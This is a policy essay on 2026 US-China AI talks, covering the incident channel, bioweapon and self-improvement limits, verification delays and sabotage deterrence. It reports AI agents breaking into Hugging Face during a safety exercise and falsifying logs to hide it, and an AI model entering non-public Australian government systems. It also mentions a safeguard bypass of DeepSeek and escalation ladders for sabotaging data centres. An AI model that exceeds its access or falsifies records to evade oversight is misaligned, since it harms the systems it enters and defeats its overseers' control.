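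Companies take the political rules seriously because regulators can keep a chatbot off the Chinese market. There is little sign that regulators apply similar pressure on biology. Like most American developers, DeepSeek and Zhipu had reported no trials with human participants to test for biological misuse by mid-2025, and FAR.AI later bypassed DeepSeek's safeguards easily. The 2023 rules also apply only to services offered to the public in China, so a company can publish a model's weights for foreigners to download without breaking the rules.

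Beijing could quickly fix part of this by adding questions about pathogens to its refusal tests. Regulators and companies know how to run these tests, so this wouldn't require a new agency. An agreement with the United States could then set the difficulty of the questions and the required refusal rate. Nothing similar exists for RSI, because none of these rules limits how a company uses its own models for research.

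### Five meetings and two versions of each

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Raised the misuse of AI, including by China | Objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Beijing, May 2026 | No mention of AI in the fact sheet | Agreement to start an official dialogue on AI |
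| Washington, September 2026 | "Super Intelligence" dialogue and a channel for "SI incidents" | "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans must take part in major military decisions | Both countries should keep AI under human control |

The Geneva meeting was the first official dialogue on AI between the two governments. It ended without a joint statement, and they held no second round while Joe Biden was president. In Lima that November, Biden and Xi promised to approach military AI prudently and affirmed, in Bill Bishop's words, "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Bishop wants to build a permanent dialogue on that affirmation.

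The Lima statement is still the clearest limit both governments have published on a use of AI. It affirms that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and it does not restrict which AI systems either country can build. Neither side can check whether the other complies, but neither has much reason to cheat, because a leader who handed that decision to a machine would give up their own power.

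Trump visited Xi in Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, from Tsinghua University's CISS, records that the two presidents agreed to launch an official AI dialogue. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists 200 Boeing aircraft, $17 billion a year in farm purchases and two new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI.

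Specialists disagreed about how much the summit had achieved for AI. CGAIG (2026), an AI governance research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, considered the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* notes that the Board of Trade deals with "non-sensitive goods". That seems to leave the hardest subjects, including AI and advanced chips, "outside the room".

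Some Americans wanted a dialogue mainly to learn about China. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the American embassy in Beijing, who argues that talking gives Washington a view of China's successes and failures. Without dialogue, she says, the United States could not understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". In Coe and Vaynman's model, governments refuse inspections because they fear exactly this kind of exploitation, and Chu's remarks are public, so Chinese officials can read them.

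According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators claimed that Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared that China, which had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, was gaining the upper hand.

**Washington.** The September summit produced the first published terms on AI under Trump. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American text, which sets up a dialogue on "Super Intelligence (SI)" where the two governments can discuss the technology's dangers and advantages. Their next exchange was due "by November 2026". The two countries also agreed to create "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

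Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives nearly the same terms, with "AI" in place of "SI" and "in November" in place of "by November". AI is the seventh of the eight items. Outside the numbered list, Xinhua adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

Xi said slightly more in private, at least by China's account. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xi told Trump the two countries could jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI. A terrorist using a chatbot to make a pathogen would count as misuse, but the phrase does not commit either country to any particular safeguard.

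Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the dialogue for the United States. Before leaving for the November meeting in Shenzhen, he said he wanted the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in charge, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that China's public summary of the September terms had not listed either subject.

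Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced what he called a very important agreement on military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

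The two halves of that statement set different limits. A drone that chose and attacked a single truck by itself would break the first limit but probably not the second. Bessent did not define "major", and a human could be involved by planning an operation, approving it or merely having the power to stop it.

China has not published the same commitment. In Xinhua's Chinese account of the meeting, Xi says that the two countries should communicate more, guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control, but he does not mention military decisions. He refers to "artificial intelligence", while Trump refers to "super intelligence". Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives Xi's words in English, also without mention of military decisions. Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, since it resembles the Lima statement, but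 it would be hard to hold him to an American official's recollection on television. More than a week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

It is also unclear whether the dialogue held the session due in November. Neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's remarks after the summit mention one. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

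### Rogue agents and the alert channel

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face gave the talks a concrete subject. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's platform during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it. Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's CSET and used to sit on OpenAI's board, calls the attack "by far the most visceral evidence" of what losing control of advanced AI could look like. The Center for American Progress wanted American officials to open the September talks with a technical briefing on the attack and take questions from the Chinese side.

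Trump and Xi agreed to the talks in May, before the attack and a month after the release of Claude Mythos Preview had alarmed both governments. But the attack probably influenced the agenda. Before the Washington summit, Bessent said the two sides had discussed out-of-control agents and cyber attacks by non-state groups, according to the Arabic news site Arab48 (2026). In the final pre-summit meetings, he concentrated on creating the alert channel, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

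Little of the channel has been put into practice, and public documents do not say who would staff it, which incidents would count or what either side should do after an alert. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that the channel would likely be used if AI agents gained unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, would separate research accidents from deliberate attacks and refer any incident involving nuclear command systems directly to the two leaders.

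Triolo thinks each country first needs a law that makes its companies report serious incidents to their own government. The Hugging Face case shows why. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI says it did not learn until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If the target had been a Chinese bank, Chinese investigators might have traced the attack to American computers a week before anyone in Washington could explain it. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

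The new channel also includes only two countries. In June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. The channel would not alert Australia to an incident like this.

### Whether the talks covered bioweapons or self-improving AI

None of the published terms mentions biological weapons or RSI. Daily Sabah says both countries are worried about AI-assisted bioweapons, but does not report that anyone put the issue on the agenda. Amodei had hoped that the September summit would produce a ban, but neither government's list of results includes one.

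Biological weapons may have come up indirectly. In late August Bessent previewed an American agenda that included guardrails to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Those guardrails would help against bioterrorists as well as hackers, although his later examples concerned cyber attacks. His plan to compare methods for testing models before release could also cover biology, if China accepts it.

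In practice, this may depend on who attends. Treasury officials, who know more about finance than biology, lead the American side. Bishop also wants Bessent in charge, but with health agencies, intelligence services and both militaries taking part as needed. He argues that a dialogue limited to civilian AI regulators could not deal with some of the worst risks. His proposed agenda includes "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones. People might have little immunity to such organisms.

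There is even less evidence on recursive self-improvement. The closest published phrase is Xi's "human control", which he has used about AI in general. Neither government is known to have proposed a mutual limit on the speed of AI research to the other.

### Washington's objections

Trump has opposed new limits at least as firmly as Beijing has. Before the September summit, he wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that this was also China's position, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). In Shenzhen, he told leaders from around the Pacific that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but also that they had to watch it and manage its "bad elements".

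That same Thursday, however, Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both favour rules aimed at safety and plan to work together on "reasonable" ones, according to Nieuws.nl's *Trump zegt dat Xi en hij streven naar gematigde AI-regels* (in Dutch). The statements can be reconciled, because a deal between two presidents is not necessarily "globalist". Together, they leave some room for a narrow agreement with China and almost none for a treaty that a UN body would enforce.

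Bessent rejected a pause on the grounds that China would not pause. The Center for American Progress suggests that Chinese cooperation might change his mind, or that he might be using China as an excuse. The Chinese foreign ministry's rejection of a slowdown makes it harder to tell which is true, because each government can now cite the other's refusal. Bessent has also argued that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

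American officials suggested asking AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information that would help prevent AI-linked cyber attacks, instead of setting binding rules. This would be quick, and companies know the most about their own models. But Moonshot and Anthropic are competitors, and the United States accuses Chinese companies of copying American models. A company would hesitate to tell a rival, or a rival's government, how its model had escaped. Self-reporting has already proved unreliable within one country, as METR found at Anthropic.

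The American government controls its own companies more than its speeches suggest. According to the Center for American Progress, it used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks and got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. The Center calls this a secret licensing system. The system exempts Chinese open-weight models, partly because American technology companies objected to restricting them. If the government published the rules, American negotiators could answer CCTV's complaint by showing that the rules are stricter for American companies than for Chinese ones.

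### First steps or the limit of the relationship

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the two countries can agree on. He argues that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither wants to make concessions. He still sees some value in talks, which could help both governments understand the risks and build confidence.

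Others see the same results as a beginning. Sam Bresnick of CSET calls a conversation about risk "the low-hanging fruit". Sisson expected no breakthrough in November but thought even a modest agreement could support later ones. In EconoTimes, Chan suggests starting with small exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

The Center for American Progress published a list of five results it wanted from the September talks, which makes a useful measure:

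1. The two governments agreed to its first request, an emergency channel, but have not published how it works.
2. They have not published a definition of a genuine security threat.
3. They set a month for further talks, although not on pacing AI development, which was the purpose of the working group it had requested.
4. They made no joint promise to publish research on controlling AI.
5. They issued separate accounts of the summit instead of a joint statement on losing control of AI.

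By December, the two governments had a way to talk about AI risks and two understandings about keeping humans involved in military decisions, one of which only the American side has described. The published terms don't limit the capabilities of AI models or how companies build them, and they don't let either side verify the other's compliance.

McGuire's argument depends on competition, so it applies much more to a speed limit on RSI than to a ban on AI help with bioweapons. The September and November results more likely omit the ban because nobody pushed for it than because relations between the two countries were too strained to allow it. The dispute over open weights would still make the details hard to agree on.

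The progress so far also depends heavily on Trump and Xi. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and China's ministries protested against new American chip rules three days before the meeting. Triolo thinks the alert channel could remain useful in periods of tension if both sides protect the sensitive information sent through it.

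### What unofficial talks have produced

Scientists have agreed on more than their governments have. At an International Dialogues on AI Safety meeting in Beijing in March 2024, leading researchers from China and the West signed a statement with five red lines for AI. The signers included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, and Andrew Yao, one of China's most respected computer scientists. Under one red line, no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Under another, no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction or to violate the biological and chemical weapons conventions.

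These correspond closely to the two narrow agreements, and the first is compatible with what Xi has said about human control. But the signatories spoke only for themselves, and the statement set no thresholds that a tester could apply. At a later meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, the group called for red lines that governments could verify.

Experts from Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution have met since 2019 to discuss AI and national security, and have worked on a shared glossary of AI terms. Liu Chong recommends this kind of work, though it is slow, and official negotiators could use the results without admitting that the other side had persuaded them. No public evidence shows that either government has changed a policy because of these meetings. Similar expert discussions took place for years before the Lima statement on nuclear weapons and may have made it easier to write.

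## What happens after a violation

After a violation, other governments have to notice signs of it, find out who is responsible, ask for an explanation, collect proof and decide how to respond. The agreement protects compliant governments only if they can finish these steps before the cheater benefits. The table gives an example for each limit, and all the durations in it are assumed.

| Stage | Secret research on recursive self-improvement (RSI) | Published model that breaks the limit on uplift |
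|---|---|---|
| Signal | 2 months, until network recorders show traffic that no declared job explains | 1 week, until testers get dangerous answers |
| Attribution | 1 month, to rule out faulty equipment | None, because the developer announces its own model |
| Consultation | 2 months of questions and denials | 1 week |
| Proof | 2 months, to arrange a visit and re-run samples | 2 weeks, to repeat the tests |
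| Response | 1 month | 1 week |
| **Total** | 8 months | 5 weeks |
| **Time the violator needs** | 6 months to catch up with the leader | 1 day for strangers to make copies |

### Secret research

Suppose that American models are six months ahead, that both countries have promised to keep their AI research at the same speed, and that China secretly doubles its own. Each month, Chinese researchers make two months' progress and the Americans make one, so the gap shrinks by a month. China catches up after six months, and if the United States takes eight months to respond, China is two months ahead by then. If the United States secretly doubled its speed for eight months instead, its lead would grow from six months to fourteen.

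If the leader is L months ahead and the cheater works k times as fast, the cheater catches up in L/(k − 1) months. Different analyses of METR's data put the recent acceleration in AI progress at between 1.1 and 2.9 times. If a cheater gained the same speed advantage over a rival that complied, closing a six-month gap could take from five years (at 1.1 times) to a little over three months (at 2.9 times).

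Catching up does not immediately change the military balance, because a government still has to turn better models into weapons or economic strength. But eight months would be a fast response. The United States took about five years just to raise Russia's suspected missile violation with Moscow.

Consultation could easily take longer than two months. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* names eight Chinese civilian and military bodies with a stake in AI safety, but finds that Beijing still has not clearly empowered anyone to evaluate frontier AI risks. American officials with a question about a data centre might spend weeks looking for someone able and authorised to answer it. After the 1972 missile agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a permanent commission to discuss suspected violations in private. The new incident channel could do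 the same for AI, though Paul Triolo, in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks it would need dedicated technical staff.

Governments cannot save time by punishing every suspicious signal. Suppose inspectors check 100 data centres every month, and each check has a 2 percent chance of a false alarm. They would get about 24 false alarms a year. If a real violation happened once in five years, fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be genuine. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay on what AI can learn from nuclear verification, Panda (2026) rightly warns against worst-case thinking.

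It would be better to start with reversible steps. In the example, the United States has ruled out faulty equipment by the end of the third month, when its lead is down to three months. It could then suspend its own speed limit for, say, 60 days while inspectors looked for proof. If American companies also doubled their speed, the lead would stop shrinking. If the suspicion proved wrong, they would return to the limit.

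### A model that nobody can recall

The stages are much shorter for a published model, but the response still comes too late. If people download 10,000 copies a day, there are 350,000 copies after five weeks. Even if governments got 99 percent of them deleted, 3,500 would remain.

People also modify published models and release the results as new ones, which would stay online if the original were taken down. Roughly 70 percent of such derivative models on Hugging Face build on Chinese models, according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*.

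A penalty can therefore only discourage the next release. To reduce the harm from a model already released, cloud companies could refuse to run it, DNA companies could check orders more strictly, and health agencies could prepare for the pathogens it helps people make. These measures don't require accusing anyone, so governments could begin them after the first bad test result, without waiting for proof.

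The right penalty also depends on whether the government intended the violation. If it happened only because a Chinese company tested its model badly, Beijing could stop the company from publishing more models until it improved its tests. Other countries would need to know exactly what the model could do. Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, thinks a major security incident could change Beijing's approach to open-weight releases. But based on how Beijing handled Covid-19, she expects the government to withhold information about what happened.

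### Which responses a cheater would believe

Resuming the restricted work is the most credible response to secret research on self-improving AI. A government can do it the same day, without revealing its evidence, and benefits from doing so. But resuming brings back the danger of uncontrolled AI that the limit was meant to reduce. The same response makes no sense when a government violates a ban on AI help with bioweapons, because an American model that helped terrorists would endanger Americans too.

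The United States could quickly cut China off from foreign cloud services, which supply a little over a fifth of the computing power available to China. This would hurt many Chinese companies. But a secret project using 5,000 smuggled chips in China would keep all its chips, so the penalty could discourage cheating without stopping a project already under way.

Broader sanctions on banks and trade would put more pressure on Beijing, but they would work slowly, and China could retaliate by withholding minerals. Publicity costs little and might work well against a company, because foreign customers could avoid a developer that testers had caught breaking the rules. Governments are better at withstanding it, as Russia did for years over its disputed missile. Chinese state media have already called Amodei's proposed slowdown a ploy to delay China's AI development, according to Hindustan Times'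 *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

A government could also try to disable the project itself. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, base a theory of deterrence on this threat. If one country raced to build AI far beyond human ability, its rivals would fear that it could use the AI to dominate them, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. They would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, and a government that expects this has little reason to try. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and argue that it already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

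"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a series of increasingly severe actions. The mildest is spying on a developer's internal messages. Next come secret attacks that spoil training runs or make chips fail more often, then open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, and then physical strikes. The most severe are attacks on many data centres and threats to targets unrelated to AI.

Sabotage is partly an alternative to treaties, since it requires no long negotiations. Hendrycks and colleagues call a treaty without verification "toothless" and expect governments to break treaties that aren't backed by a threat of force. But the threat of sabotage could also help inspectors gain access, because a government could protect its ordinary data centres by showing inspectors what they do.

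An attack could be useful even if it only delayed a project. In the earlier example, if sabotage stopped China's secret research for three months, China would catch up in month twelve instead of month six, because the Americans would keep advancing. The attack would still have to come before the project succeeded, whereas nuclear retaliation can deter a strike even if it comes after that strike. MAIM therefore needs timely detection as much as a treaty does.

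It is also unclear what would trigger an attack. Every leading developer already uses AI in its research, so a rival could mistake a commercial upgrade for a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that governments should clarify the escalation ladder in advance and make their willingness to use it known. They also want inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from consumer services. But a government could know how a rival would attack without knowing what would provoke an attack, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves call defining the thresholds a "wicked" problem with no purely technical solution.

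Governments might try to hide or bury their projects. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build and push total spending to several hundred billion dollars, while hackers and disloyal employees could still reach it. This argument is good for the largest training runs but much weaker for automated research on a few thousand chips in ordinary buildings, or for a model whose developer keeps copies elsewhere. They suggest that AI inspectors could eventually help with smaller projects, but call the idea speculative.

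Iran's experience suggests that sabotage is harder than the theory implies. Stuxnet, the cyberattack that Hendrycks and colleagues use as an example, damaged Iranian centrifuges but did not end uranium enrichment. According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), later American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities had not succeeded by November 2026. Some of those facilities were deep underground, but they were also large and well known.

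An attack could also lead to a wider war between nuclear powers. To reduce that risk, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building data centres far from cities and preparing cyberattacks that would make bombing unnecessary. Some cyberattacks would be hard to notice because training runs often fail anyway. But a developer that blames its own software for a failed run won't know it has been punished, so the safest attacks are also the least likely to deter cheating.

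The United States is very unlikely to bomb a Chinese data centre because a company skipped a 60-day wait. The threat would be more believable if the data centre appeared to be part of a bid for dominance. China could make the same threat against American companies, which seem closer to automating their research. Once a model has been published, nobody can recall it through sabotage.

### Whether a lead leaves room for cheating

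If the United States cannot respond quickly to a violation, it might rely on its lead instead. The argument is that it could then accept weak verification, because some Chinese cheating would narrow the gap without closing it. In the example above, a six-month lead is too short, because China would catch up two months before the United States responded. With the fifteen-month lead that Amodei hopes tighter chip controls could produce, the United States would still be seven months ahead when it responded.

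But Amodei also wants American companies to use their lead for safety work, which would shrink it. If they used four months of a six-month lead while China kept going, a cheater working at double speed could close the remaining two-month gap in two months. Theft or distillation of American models could shorten the lead further. R Street Institute opposes any enforceable limits on American companies because other countries could use those limits to catch up.

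America's sevenfold advantage in computing power protects it better than its lead in models. If China caught up in models, America would still have that advantage, and American companies could use it to pull ahead again once the limit no longer applied.

China has no such margin. If undetected American cheating could leave it fourteen months behind, it should want stronger verification than the United States does, although it is more secretive. Even if both sides kept the agreement, China would remain in second place. China refuses nuclear limits for a similar reason, according to The Star's *US unlikely to convince China to join new nuclear arms control agreement* (2026).

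NIPP expects China to cheat, and argues that China favours limits on AI because it is behind. The two views are easier to reconcile if they concern different limits. A limit on the speed of AI development suits the United States because it preserves the gap between the countries, whereas a common ceiling on capability suits China because it would let China catch up while American companies waited.

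Beijing may also prefer not to sign any agreement. Seth Center, who led the American delegation at the 2024 AI talks, says in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that China might see an American slowdown as an opportunity for Chinese companies to keep selling their models around the world while the United States worried about safety.

### Treaties, executive agreements and parallel pledges

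The legal form of an agreement affects how easily a government can leave it and whether companies have to obey it. An American treaty needs two thirds of the Senate, or 67 votes if all 100 senators vote. Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Senate, according to Wiblin, so at least eleven Republicans would have to vote for it. Only seventeen senators, all Democrats, signed a September letter asking Trump to seek common testing rules with China and consider a mutual pause (IANS, *US senators seek AI safety pact with China*, 2026).

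Ratification by Congress protects an agreement less than Senator Thom Tillis implies, since Trump left the 1987 missile treaty without a vote in Congress. In a conversation transcribed by Brookings (2026), Tillis said he wants a binding, ratified agreement, which should in theory outlast a president's personal promise. He warned that Xi knows Trump will leave office in January 2029 and that anything they agree is only as good as the days remaining.

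A president can make an executive agreement without the Senate, and a successor can abandon it just as easily. The government may also lack the power to make companies comply with it. Congress could solve this by passing an ordinary law, as it did to approve the 1972 missile deal. The law would normally need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so four Republicans would be enough if every Democrat agreed. The president would have to support it too, because overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

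With parallel pledges, each government announces its own limit and drops it if the other cheats. No legislature has to approve the pledges, but separate texts make it easy for each side to insist that it kept its promise. Before the September summit, Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University told Hindustan Times that unilateral steps of this kind were more likely than a concrete joint agreement. The November understanding on military AI is even weaker. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it appeared in no written statement, so the two governments would have no text to consult in a dispute.

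Parallel laws with a shared written test would probably be enough for uplift, because each side can test the other's models. A speed limit on RSI would need an agreement that Congress had approved, since companies would give up far more by complying. The law could suspend the American limit automatically if the president certified a Chinese violation. This would partly address NIPP's warning about unequal enforcement.

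### What negotiators expect, and what an accident could change

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the brothers who co-founded Gladstone AI, published *Arms control negotiators think there won't be a U.S.-China AI treaty* in 2026. Shapira introduces it as based on interviews with "the top arms control negotiators" but does not say how many the brothers interviewed or how, so it is hard to tell how widely negotiators share this doubt. But other evidence supports it. The Asia Society expects the US–China process to take at least one to two years and not to end in a single arms control treaty, and Perry World House thinks governments are unlikely to rebuild the old system of nuclear treaties.

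The Harrises expect a deadly AI accident to bring Trump and Xi together. In their example, 93 million people lose power for a month and two million die. Jeremie Harris does not reject agreements with China in general, and Nonzero cites him as evidence that China hawks can come to favour them. He worries that such a deal would come before there are tools to verify it.

The Cold War partly supports this prediction. According to CFR's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, American and Soviet nuclear talks produced nothing substantive until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Within nine months, the two governments had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. CFR adds that China is sceptical about arms control partly because it never went through a comparable crisis.

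But negotiators had been working on a test ban since 1958, so much of the preparation was done when the crisis came. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on inspections. A hurried AI deal would probably leave out secret automated research for the same reason. Panda therefore recommends doing the technical work now, even if a political opportunity seems unlikely, and proposes an exchange between verification experts.
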